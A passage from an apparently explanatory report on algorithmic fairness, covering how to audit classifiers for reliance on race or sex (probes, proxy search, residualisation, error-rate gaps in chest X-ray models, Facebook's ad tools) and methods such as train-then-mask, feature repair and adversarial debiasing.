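| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
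| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to detect race in one. Its general-purpose features still preserved the information, and even an untrained network's random calculations preserved some of it. An auditor should therefore run the same probe on an untrained network and on one trained for something else. If the probe predicts race no more accurately from the disease model than from those two networks, the disease model's training has probably not made race any easier to detect.

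Even a much higher score would not prove that the classifier uses the attribute. Glocker and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts objects by colour, using two numbers that together encode both colour and shape. A probe for shape could score perfectly even if the network's last layer weights the two numbers so that shape has no effect on the answer. They compare the probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. Gichoya's team had earlier used a similar probe to argue that disease models are likely to use racial cues in their decisions, and Glocker and colleagues object that the probe could not establish this.

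For their own test, they used multitask learning, training one network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race helped with diagnosis, the patterns for race and disease should line up inside the network. They mostly did not, and the network was no better at finding disease than one trained on disease alone. Some statistical tests did find a link between race and the score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), so the researchers did not rule out that the network used race. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Preventing Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, also use multitask learning to test whether a clinical model relies on a sensitive attribute.

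### Searching a linear model for proxies

When a model has named inputs and a simple structure, an auditor can search it for proxies directly. Datta and colleagues had defined a proxy as a part of the model that is both associated with the protected attribute and influential on the output, but checking every part was too slow for large models. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a fast method for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs:

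Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ.

They define a component of the model as any sum that includes some fraction of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

Fractions of terms matter because all of one term plus half of another may correlate more strongly with race than either term alone or both in full. The association between a component P and the protected attribute Z is their squared correlation, Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) Var(Z)). The component's influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions Ŷ, Var(P) / Var(Ŷ).

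The auditor chooses one threshold for association with Z and another for influence. Among the components whose association is above the threshold, a computer finds the most influential one, searching once for positive correlations with Z and once for negative ones. The model contains a proxy if either search finds a component whose influence also passes its threshold, and otherwise contains none.

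The exact version of this search is hard to solve and sometimes stops early. Yeom and colleagues therefore offer an approximate version that takes less than a second. It never misses a proxy, but it can raise false alarms because it overestimates influence, by a factor of three or four in most of their tests. They advise against setting either threshold much higher than 0.05. An association of 0.05 is not negligible, since it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

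They tried the method on a model that the Chicago police used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. They had no access to the model, so they trained a linear model to imitate it, which explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. They found only weak proxies for race, with no component that had both an association with race above about 0.04 and an influence above 0.05. Much of what they found came from a single input, gang membership. An auditor who considers an input justified can exempt it and search for other proxies. With gang membership exempt, no remaining proxy had an association of 0.033 or more.

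In the second test, Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, after removing those that measured race directly. The highest association between any single input and race was 0.73. The search found a combination of 58 inputs with an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked the inputs one at a time would have missed this combination. Exempting any single input made little difference, because the others could replace it.

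The search also found a component with an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions did. This is possible because other parts of the model cancelled most of it out. A component whose effect the rest of the model cancels may not be objectionable, so an auditor needs to examine what the search finds before calling it discrimination.

The method works only for linear models and detects only linear associations. A neural network has no short list of weighted terms to search.

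### Comparing inputs that differ only in the attribute

A more direct way to test whether a classifier uses an attribute is to give it two inputs that differ only in that attribute. If the classifier has a column for sex, the auditor can copy every record, flip the value in that column and count how many predictions change. Any change proves that the classifier uses the column. Researchers test language models for hiring bias similarly.

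Once a developer has deleted the group column, an auditor cannot flip its value. The lender with two postcodes would pass this test perfectly because its classifier has no such column. The auditor has to decide what else would be different about an applicant from the other group, which for this lender is the postcode.

Suppose the auditor replaces each applicant's postcode with one drawn at random from the other group, and 68% of the lender's decisions change. Some decisions would change even if the new postcode came from the applicant's own group, so the auditor repeats the test with postcodes drawn from that group, and 32% change. The difference of 36 percentage points is the effect of group.

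When there are more than a few features, the auditor has to change several at once and may create records of people who could not exist, such as a man with a record of pregnancy. A classifier's predictions for such records are weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. The test can't be done on X-rays, because nobody knows how to change a patient's race in an image without changing anything else.

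### Removing the attribute from the representation

Residualisation avoids this problem by editing the representation instead of the image. The auditor fits a linear regression that predicts each number in the representation from the attribute. When the attribute has two values, the fit is simply the average for each group. The auditor subtracts the fitted values, retrains the last layer of the classifier on what remains and compares the results:

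dependence = AUROC before removal − AUROC after removal.

In the postcode lender example, suppose the representation is a single number, 1 for the north and 0 for the south. It averages 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Subtracting each group's average gives northerners 0.2 and southerners −0.8 in A, and northerners 0.8 and southerners −0.2 in B. A logistic regression trained on these values predicts repayment no better than chance, with the AUROC falling from 0.56 to 0.50.

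The lender who used income instead of postcode lends in a city where repayment depends on income alone. The groups differ in income exactly as they differed in postcode, so the subtraction leaves the same four values. This time the retrained classifier predicts repayment as well as before.

| | Lender using postcode | Lender using income |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUROC for group | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC for repayment, before removal | 0.56 | 0.67 |
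| AUROC for repayment, after removal | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Gap in approvals among people who would repay | 60 points | 57 points |

These lenders can be distinguished by residualisation but not by a probe. Postcode helped the first lender only by revealing group membership, whereas income helped the second in its own right. But creditworthy members of group B fare almost equally badly with both lenders, so error rates need a separate test.

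Subtracting the group averages removed the difference between them, but it also left four values that each occur in only one group. A non-linear probe could therefore identify every applicant's group with certainty, up from 80% of applicants before the subtraction.

### Encoding without much use

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of encoding and use. It covers 230,697 chest X-rays of 60,518 patients at a Boston hospital and six foundation models, which are large models that other people reuse as a starting point for their own tasks. The researchers trained linear classifiers on each model's representations to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. They residualised 24 patient attributes one at a time: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 conditions from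 the patients' records. This made 1,440 combinations of model, finding and attribute.

| Attribute | Probe's AUROC | Average loss of AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.009 |
| Asthma | 0.636 | under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recover, but removing it barely reduced performance. Heart failure was harder to recover, yet removing it reduced performance about twelve times as much as removing race did. The models encoded age strongly, and removing it reduced performance by 0.012.

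The loss depended mainly on how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding in the hospital's data. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, which compares the odds of the finding in people with and without the attribute. The size of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in the losses. For attributes with two values, adding encoding strength explained only another 0.6 percentage points. The choice of model made little difference, since the attributes ranked in nearly the same order for all six.

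This is good evidence that a high probe score is a poor guide to how much a classifier relies on an attribute, but weaker evidence that these classifiers treat patients alike regardless of race. The removal was linear, and afterwards a non-linear probe could still recover sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91. Some of that information may be a by-product of the subtraction, as with the lender's four values, but a non-linear classifier might still be able to use it. The researchers also tried a non-linear removal method on five of the attributes. Sex and race again had the smallest losses, about a fifth of the loss for heart failure, so the ranking does not seem to depend on the linear method.

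The loss in AUROC also measures how useful the attribute is for prediction, which is not quite the same as how much it affects the predictions. A classifier could slightly lower every Black patient's risk score. If that had no effect on AUROC, removing race would not reduce AUROC, even though some patients' results would change. Retraining adds uncertainty because it produces a different classifier. To measure use, an auditor should also count how many individual predictions change.

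Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune the foundation models they studied, whereas hospitals often use models fine-tuned for a specific task. Their data came from one hospital and included many intensive-care and emergency patients. In a smaller check on data from elsewhere, removing race also caused almost no loss, but that data lacked the records needed to test the other conditions.

### Do the groups have different error rates?

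For a screening tool, the most important error is usually underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy. An auditor fixes the cutoff the tool will use, then compares the share of sick patients in each group that the tool classifies as healthy. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more often than others. On a test set that three radiologists had also assessed, the gaps between groups were much larger for the model than for the radiologists.

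Some gaps in such results come from very small samples. In a Spanish dataset, Yang and colleagues report a 100-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults in how often the model missed a breathing tube. Only 163 images showed a tube, so some age groups must have had very few. Confidence intervals for each group are essential with samples this small.

A real gap can also have causes other than the model. Glocker and colleagues set one cutoff for everyone to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. For the label "no finding", the rate for Black patients was 3 points higher in one dataset and 5 points higher in another, so the models were more likely to label sick Black patients as healthy. But the Black patients were younger on average, and disease rates differed between groups. The researchers then drew new test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. The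 "no finding" gap disappeared in the first dataset and shrank in the second, but the models were still worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients.

Resampling like this helps locate the cause of a gap, but it doesn't remove the gap for patients. The hospital will use the tool on the people who come in, so an auditor should report both sets of results.

A gap in error rates also does not show that the classifier uses the protected attribute. According to MIT News (2024), one earlier study found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest fairness gaps. Kim and colleagues found no such pattern between a model's dependence on race and its gap. One of the two models that depended most on race had the smallest gap between racial groups. Across nine models, the AUROC for detecting a finding differed by 0.069 on average between the best and worst of four racial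 groups. Removing race from the six main models barely changed their gap (0.071 before, 0.070 after), and removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079.

The result for race is not very surprising, because residualising race shifts all the scores within a racial group by the same amount, and AUROC within a group depends only on the order of the scores. The AUROC gap could therefore change only as far as retraining changed the classifier's weights. But the shift can easily move people across a shared cutoff. Kim and colleagues report gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false positive rates by age and race, well above the gaps in AUROC. A test of whether removing an attribute makes decisions fairer should therefore measure error rates at the cutoff.

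### Encoding and privacy

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested whether a model that encodes patients' demographics is also more likely to reveal whose records it was trained on. An attacker may be able to work this out because models tend to be more confident about cases from their training data. Askari and Golnari sampled 15,000 patients from each of two public chest X-ray collections and trained sets of 200 small classifiers on representations from foundation models. They trained each classifier on a random half of the patients available for training, so they could compare its scores for patients it had and had not been trained on.

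Askari and Golnari found that how strongly a model encoded a patient's sex, race or age did not predict how exposed that patient was. Failing to find a link does not prove there is none, so they also tested whether any link was small enough to ignore. In the first collection, all 72 tests met this standard. In the second, six tests for age did not, but patients whose age the model encoded more strongly were slightly less exposed.

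The type of classifier and the length of training mattered much more. With one foundation model, the attack had an AUROC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a larger one after 30 rounds of training, even though the two detected disease about equally well. Patients with unusual findings were also more vulnerable to the attack.

The researchers then erased sex, race and age from the representations with a linear method. The attack worked as well as before, but some of the fairness gaps shrank. With the foundation model BiomedCLIP, the gap in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054. With another, RAD-DINO, it fell from 0.136 to 0.101. The Black–white gap also shrank with BiomedCLIP, but that result is too uncertain to count as a finding. All these results come from only three repetitions and from small classifiers on top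 of frozen models, so the exact sizes are uncertain. As in Kim and colleagues' study, the erasure was incomplete, and a non-linear probe could still recover sex from RAD-DINO with a score of 0.994.

The finding on age fits the point about cutoffs, because erasing an attribute can reduce a gap in error rates even when the attribute contributes little to accuracy. It also means that removing demographic information may help with fairness, but a developer can't count on it to protect patients' privacy, which needs its own audit.

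### The order in which to run the tests

An audit should begin with error rates by group, calculated at the cutoff used in practice and reported with confidence intervals. These rates measure what happens to people, and calculating them requires only predictions, outcomes and group membership. If the rates differ, resampling the test set so that the groups match in age or disease rates can show how much of the gap comes from those differences. The audit should continue even if the rates are equal, because the labels themselves may be biased. The health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness looked fair when its predictions were compared with actual costs.

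Probes should come next because they are quick to run and can shorten the list of attributes to investigate. If neither a linear nor a non-linear probe beats chance on a large enough sample, the classifier probably has little information about the attribute to use. A high score is only a reason to test the attribute further. When there are many candidates, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with those that have the highest odds ratio with the outcome in local data. Protected attributes should be tested wherever they rank, because this method would put heart failure ahead of race, and few people would object to a chest X-ray model that takes account of heart failure.

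The best test of use depends on the model. Proxy search suits a linear model with named inputs, though it can miss non-linear proxies. Paired inputs suit any model if the auditor can construct realistic counterparts to its inputs, but they miss anything the auditor forgets to change. Residualisation is usually the practical choice for images. Because it can miss non-linear use, the auditor should repeat it with a non-linear method before concluding that the classifier ignores the attribute. After each removal, the auditor should compare individual predictions and error rates as well as AUROC.

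All of these tests need a record of the attribute for at least a sample of people, so they can't detect whether a classifier depends on an attribute that nobody recorded.

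## Changing the inputs: deleting, repairing or averaging out features

When tests show that a classifier relies on race or sex, the easiest thing a developer can try is changing the data and leaving the learning algorithm as it is. The developer can delete features, rewrite their values, or keep the protected attribute for training and neutralise its effect afterwards.

### Deleting the attribute: Facebook's audience tool

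Facebook once ran two versions of the same tool, one with sensitive features and one without, which gave researchers a rare chance to test the effect of deleting them on a large real system. The original tool, Lookalike Audiences, took a list of people from an advertiser (the source audience) and found other users who resembled them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook under the Fair Housing Act. Facebook settled the case a year later, agreeing to build Special Ad Audiences, a version for housing, job and credit ads that did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, interests or zip code.

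Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions. To test for gender, they used New York voter records to make seven source audiences of 10,000 people each, ranging from all women to all men. Each tool then built an audience of about 2.3 million users from each source. They paid to show every audience the same ad and recorded who received it. They chose a neutral ad for Google's search engine because Facebook automatically detected job and housing ads and would not have allowed them with the original tool.

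With an all-female source, women made up 96.1% of the people who received the ad through the original tool and 91.2% through the modified one. With an all-male source, men made up over 99% through the original tool and over 95% through the modified one. Both tools' audiences also followed the source in age. The tools differed most for sources aged 65 and over, where the modified tool's audience was up to six years younger on average.

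Facebook does not report the race of people who see an ad, so the researchers had to measure it differently. They used North Carolina's voter records to build source audiences of 10,000 Black and 10,000 white voters, plus separate reference lists of 900,000 voters of each race. Facebook tells advertisers roughly how many people an ad could reach in a day. The researchers could work out how much of a reference list an audience contained by excluding the list from the audience and measuring how far this estimate fell.

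| Source audience | Tool | Share of Black reference list in the audience | Share of white reference list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Modified | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Modified | 10.4% | 35.8% |

When the researchers repeated this with other random samples, the modified tool was as skewed as the original for white sources and slightly more skewed for Black sources. Most people in these audiences were on neither reference list, so the result is only suggestive evidence about the audiences as a whole.

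Source lists chosen purely by gender or race are a severe test, because the people on them have almost nothing else in common. The researchers therefore also tried advertising jobs to people who resemble an employer's current staff, as an employer might. They generated 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real users, and gave them to the modified tool. Men made up 88% of the people shown the resulting job ad, compared with 54% when the source was a random set of Americans. Only 63% of Facebook's employees were men, so the tool seems to have exaggerated the workforce's skew, at least for this employer.

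Changing the audience tool also did not change the next stage, in which Facebook decides who in the audience sees a particular ad. When the audience was built from a random source, men made up 28% of the people shown an ad for supermarket jobs and 66% of those shown an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped using the modified tool for housing ads under a settlement in June 2022, according to the Justice Department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The department had alleged that the tool relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Writing for Meta in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) says the company has discontinued the tool. Meta also introduced a Variance Reduction System for the delivery stage, first for housing ads in January 2023 and then for job and credit ads that October.

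The new system uses demographics instead of ignoring them. It estimates race from surnames and zip codes, compares the demographics of the people who have seen an ad with those of the people eligible to see it, and adjusts the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same ads with and without the system. It reduced the demographic differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an ad with a fixed budget reached fewer people. Court oversight of the settlement was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department.

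### Deleting the proxies as well

Besides protected attributes, Facebook had already deleted zip code, school and interests, which matter here mainly as proxies. Deleting more proxies might have helped, but a developer can't find them all by checking features one at a time. The weak features described earlier each have a correlation of just under 0.1 with group membership, so a developer who deletes every feature with a correlation of 0.1 or more would keep them all, even though 400 of them together identify a person's group 98% of the time.

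Features can also reveal the group in combination when none of them does alone. Suppose half the applicants in each group use a large bank and half a small one, and half have a phone contract and half prepay. Neither feature correlates with group. But if the people with contracts are the large bank's customers in group A and the small bank's customers in group B, the two features together identify everyone's group. Real data are rarely this neat, though Yeom and colleagues found a strong proxy for race made up of 58 inputs.

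A stricter limit on correlation would remove more proxies but also more of the information the lender needs. Income and postcode have the same correlation with group in the two lender examples, so a rule based on correlation would have to delete both or keep both. Deleting postcode costs the first lender its 75 units of profit, while deleting income costs the second lender 208. Deleting income can also hurt group B, which the rule was meant to protect, because the lender could no longer identify the group's 100 high earners as good risks.

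### Keeping the attribute for training, then averaging it out

A developer can avoid much of this loss by including the protected attribute during training. Leaving a variable out of a regression changes the weights on any remaining variables that correlate with it. This effect, called omitted-variable bias, explains how postcode became useful to the lender.

Let N be 1 for applicants in the north and 0 for those in the south, and let G be 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Members of A repay 20 points more often than members of B wherever they live, so a regression on both variables gives

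repayment = 0.50 + 0 × N + 0.20 × G.

If the lender deletes G, a regression on postcode alone gives

repayment = 0.54 + 0.12 × N.

Postcode has gained 12 points because 80% of northerners belong to A, compared with 20% of southerners. A northerner is therefore 60 points more likely to belong to A, and membership of A is worth 20 points of repayment:

0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12.

To remove this effect, the lender trains the model with group included, then scores every applicant using the same value of G. Half the applicants belong to A, so the average value of G is 0.5, and everyone gets a score of 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 60%. Northerners and southerners now have equal scores, so the gap in approvals disappears, but the lender also loses its 75 units of profit. The scores still aren't calibrated by group, because members of A repay at 70% and members of B at 50%.

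Averaging out changes nothing for the lender who uses income. Income gets a weight of 33 points and group gets zero, so high earners still score 77% and low earners 43%, and the 60-point gap in approvals remains. The method therefore suits someone who objects to proxies, but not someone who objects to unequal approval rates whatever their cause. When a feature is partly a proxy and partly relevant, the method separates the two effects. If living in the north raised repayment by 5 points in both groups, postcode would get a weight of 17 points if the model left out group and 5 points if it included group.

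Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind for models that set prices or determine eligibility. Using data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers, they argued that it can eliminate proxy effects while preserving accuracy that a ban on contentious variables would lose. Similarly, one of Prince and Schwarcz's legal remedies would require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

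Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, developed a version for classifiers called "train then mask". The developer trains on all the features, then sets the protected attribute to one value for everybody (for example, treating every applicant as female). The developer then adds to every score the constant that makes the classifier most accurate on separate validation data. If the lender treated everyone as a member of B, every applicant would score 50%, and a constant of 10 points would bring them to the same 60% as before.

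Ghili and colleagues also offer a way to recognise proxying, which is to compare a classifier with the most accurate one, which uses every feature including the protected one. If the classifier ranks people within a group differently, it is probably using other features as proxies. The postcode lender's classifier changes the ranking in this way. Every member of A had the same score when the group column was included, but without it, northerners in A score 12 points above southerners.

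They tested train then mask on three public datasets with a linear support vector machine. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

| Task and protected attribute | Attribute used | Attribute deleted | Train then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 82.5%, 17.0 points | 82.4%, 16.3 points | 82.3%, 9.2 points |
| Good credit, by age | 75%, 26 points | 73%, 23 points | 74%, 19 points |
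| Reoffending, by race | 76.8%, 35 points | 76.5%, 22 points | 76.6%, 20 points |

Train then mask gave the smallest gap on all three, with almost no loss of accuracy, but its advantage over simple deletion was large only for income. That advantage came mostly from predicting high incomes for fewer men (18.8%, down from 24.3% with deletion). The share of women predicted to have high incomes rose only from 8.0% to 9.6%.

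Train then mask has an advantage over demographic parity when a group does well despite discrimination. In an invented admissions example from Ghili and colleagues, a college admits three of four applicants from the protected group and two of four from the other. But it also rejects a protected applicant with the same test score and activities as someone it admits from the other group. Equalising the admission rates would make things worse for the protected group, whereas train then mask would give these two applicants the same score.

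All of this assumes that the protected attribute's effect is separate from the effects of the other features. Suppose that living in the north raised repayment in group A but lowered it in group B. The method would then favour northerners if it treated everyone as a member of A and southerners if it treated everyone as a member of B, and it gives no reason to prefer either. A neural network can learn many such interactions. When Ghili and colleagues used one on the credit data, it still reversed the order of 26% of the pairs of people within the same group, compared with 33% after simple deletion.

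A non-linear model's output for a G of 0.5 may also be meaningless, because nobody in the training data has that value. It is safer to score each applicant once as a member of A and once as a member of B, and average the two scores. Some proxying can remain even in a linear model if its training penalises large weights, as ridge regression does, because part of the weight that belongs to group then shifts to postcode.

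Averaging corrects for some biased labels but not others. If the lender's records understate repayment equally for everyone in group B, the error goes into the weight on group, and averaging removes it from the comparison between applicants. But suppose a collections office in the south wrongly records 10 of every 100 borrowers there as defaulters, whatever their group. Postcode then gets a weight of 10 points even with group in the model. After averaging, northerners score 60% and southerners 50%, and the lender again approves 80% of A and 20% of B.

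The lender also needs to know the group of everyone in its training data, which the law may restrict, but not the group of new applicants.

### Repairing the values of features

A developer can also change the features so that they no longer reveal the group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) begins with the 80% rule, a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates. Under this rule, a process has disparate impact if it selects the disadvantaged group at no more than 80% of the rate for the other group. The postcode lender approves 20% of B and 80% of A, a ratio of 25%.

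Feldman and colleagues point out that any approval rule with a large gap is also a way to guess people's group. One can guess A for everyone the lender approves and B for everyone it refuses. This guess is wrong for 20% of A and 20% of B. The average of these two error rates, the balanced error rate, is

(1 + P(approved | B) − P(approved | A)) / 2 = (1 + 0.2 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.2,

where 0.5 is no better than chance. For a rule that only just fails the 80% test, the balanced error rate is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the approval rate in group B. With β at 0.2, the limit is 0.475. If nobody can guess the group from the features with an error that low, then no rule that uses those features and approves 20% of B can fail the 80% test.

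An auditor can therefore check the data without access to the lender's model. Because the check uses all the features at once, it covers combinations that a search for individual proxies would miss. But the check is only as good as the classifier that makes the guesses, and it is hard to pass when a process selects very few people, since the limit is then close to 0.5.

If the data fail the test, the repair gives each feature the same distribution in every group while preserving the order of people within their group. Suppose the 80th percentile of income is 60,000 in group A and 40,000 in group B. The repair replaces both incomes with a value between them, such as 50,000. A partial repair moves each income only some of the way, which gives up less accuracy but leaves a larger gap between the groups.

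Feldman and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier, and none showed disparate impact on data that had passed the check. At the same level of fairness, the repair also gave higher accuracy than the earlier methods they compared it with. They add that a loss of accuracy may be desirable if the accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination.

But repairing a relevant feature can be expensive. Suppose the lender who uses income can rank applicants by their exact earnings, although repayment depends only on whether someone is a high or a low earner. After a full repair, the top 20% of each group are all high earners and the bottom 20% are all low earners. The middle 60% are high earners in A and low earners in B. These middle applicants now have the same repaired incomes in both groups, and together they repay at 60%, which just meets the lender's cutoff. The lender therefore approves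 the top 80% of each group, which closes the gap in approvals but cuts its profit from 208 units to 83. It lends to 300 low earners in B while refusing every low earner in A.

The lender also has to know each new applicant's group, because the repair depends on the applicant's rank within it. Two people with the same income can get different decisions because of their race or sex, which may be disparate treatment. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach resembles selection practices that have come under legal scrutiny.

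Repairing features one at a time can also leave combinations that reveal a person's group. The bank and phone features in the earlier example already have the same distribution in both groups, so the repair would not change them, and together they would still identify everyone's group.

### Distorting images to disguise demographics

An X-ray has no data columns, such as income, to repair. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) instead tried distorting the images, hoping to hide demographic cues more than signs of disease. They rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees in either direction, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect. They used 194,359 X-rays from 44,953 patients.

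Networks trained to recognise race did much worse on the distorted images. Their AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.826 for Black patients and from 0.937 to 0.712 for Asian patients. Age also became harder to recognise, but the AUROC for sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. The AUROC of a network trained to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia, fell relatively little, from about 0.744 to 0.724.

The gaps between groups are less encouraging. For the network trained on distorted images and tested on ordinary ones, the average gap in error rates changed as follows:

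| Groups | Gap with ordinary training | Gap with distorted training images |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Age | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| Sex | 0.027 | 0.021 |

The before and after confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Some other gaps grew, including the AUROC gaps between age groups (from 0.114 to 0.125) and between the sexes (from 0.010 to 0.014).

Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps in error rates to the network's reduced ability to detect demographics, but their figures fit this explanation poorly. The gap shrank by 22% for sex, which remained almost perfectly detectable, and by only 5% for race, which became much harder to detect. Training on varied images may have improved the network in some other way, or the changes may be mostly noise.

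The effects were larger for brain scans. In a set of 1,195 scans, distortion cut the AUROC for recognising sex from 0.856 to 0.555. The gap between the sexes in error rates for detecting Alzheimer's disease fell from 0.258 to 0.178, and the gap between age groups fell from 0.273 to 0.128. These figures are very uncertain because the scans came from only 272 patients and the test set contained only 243 scans.

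Hospitals can also average a network's predictions over several distorted copies of each new image, without retraining the network. With twelve copies of each X-ray, the racial gap in error rates fell from 0.055 to 0.047, but the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) rose from 0.044 to 0.060. Neither version of distortion requires a record of patients' race, age or sex, although a hospital would need one to find out which gaps had grown.

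## Training a classifier to hide a known attribute

After a developer changes the inputs, a network can still use any information about race or sex that remains in them. If the training data includes the attribute, the developer can instead train the network to keep it out of its internal representation. In the best-known method, adversarial debiasing, the developer trains a second classifier to guess the attribute and trains the network to make those guesses fail.

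### The encoder, the task head and the adversary

The network has two parts. The encoder h turns an input x into a representation h(x), and the task head c predicts the label y from it. The second classifier, called the adversary, predicts the protected attribute z from the same representation. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write the two goals as follows, with a weight λ added here:

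adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), z)

encoder and task head: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

L is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary predicts badly, and λ sets the size of that reward. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. The developer discards the adversary after training, so the finished classifier doesn't need anyone's race or sex as an input. This fits the legal compromise in which only the learning algorithm has access to the attribute.

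The idea of learning a fair representation predates this method. In 2013 Zemel and colleagues mapped people to prototypes so that the chance of being mapped to a given prototype was the same for every group. In 2016 Edwards and Storkey added an adversary. In 2018 Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell gave the adversary the classifier's prediction instead of its representation. That same year, Madras and colleagues aimed to limit the unfairness of any classifier later trained on the representation.

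### One update through gradient reversal

The adversary and the encoder need to push the same loss in opposite directions. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this in 2015 with a gradient reversal layer, which they designed for networks that have to work on data from a new source. A gradient measures how much the loss would rise if a weight rose slightly, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient going back to the encoder by −λ.

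Suppose the lender with two postcodes also knows whether applicants have a good payment history. Half the people in each group and postcode do. They repay 20 points more often than their group's average, and the others 20 points less often. The encoder computes a single number,

h = w₁ × postcode + w₂ × history,

where postcode is +1 for the north and −1 for the south, and history is +1 for good and −1 for bad. Living in the north is worth 12 points of repayment and a good history 40, so ordinary training gives weights in the ratio 0.3 to 1. To keep the arithmetic short, both the task head and the adversary are linear here and use squared error. One update with λ = 1 then goes like this:

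1. The encoder computes h for every applicant, and the adversary fits its best guess of group (+1 for A, −1 for B), which is 0.165h.
2. The gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the postcode weight is −0.18, so a larger weight would make group easier to guess.
3. The reversal layer turns −0.18 into +0.18.
4. The task loss contributes a gradient of zero, because ordinary training has already found the best weight for predicting repayment. The total is 0.18, and a step size of 0.1 lowers the postcode weight from 0.30 to 0.28.

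As the postcode weight falls, predictions of repayment get worse and the task loss pulls the weight back up. If the task head and the adversary refit fully after each step, the two forces balance at a postcode weight of about 0.09 when λ is 1 and about 0.013 when λ is 10 (for a history weight of 1). A larger λ hides more of the attribute, but in this example no finite value brings the weight to zero.

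### Matching the groups' distributions

A developer can also do without an adversary by measuring how far apart the groups' representations are and adding that distance to the task loss. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar people's representations are within groups and between them:

MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

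For the original lender, let the similarity be 1 for two people with the same postcode and 0 otherwise. Two random members of the same group share a postcode 68% of the time, and a random member of A shares one with a random member of B 32% of the time. The result is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72, and it would be zero if the same proportion of each group lived in the north.

Other methods limit the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that a person's representation falls in any one set. For the lender, this distance is 0.6, because 80% of A and 20% of B live in the north. No classifier that uses only the representation can have an approval gap larger than this distance, and the lender's 60-point gap equals it.

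Distribution matching avoids the contest between two networks that can make training unstable. But the maximum mean discrepancy depends on how the developer defines similarity, and with a poor definition it can miss a difference that a classifier would find. The estimate is also noisy when a training batch contains few members of one group.

In these basic forms, both approaches are designed for marginal invariance, meaning that the representation has the same distribution in every group. For class-conditional invariance, the developer has to compare people with the same true label. In distribution matching, the developer matches repayers in A to repayers in B, and defaulters to defaulters. In adversarial training, the developer gives the adversary the true label as an extra input, so that the encoder is penalised only for information about group membership that the label doesn't already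 provide.

The choice between marginal and class-conditional invariance matters whenever base rates differ between groups. A representation that contained only the correct answer, repay or default, would then fail marginal invariance but satisfy class-conditional invariance, just as a perfect classifier would fail demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds. Marginal invariance therefore suits a developer who wants demographic parity, while class-conditional invariance suits one who wants equalized odds.

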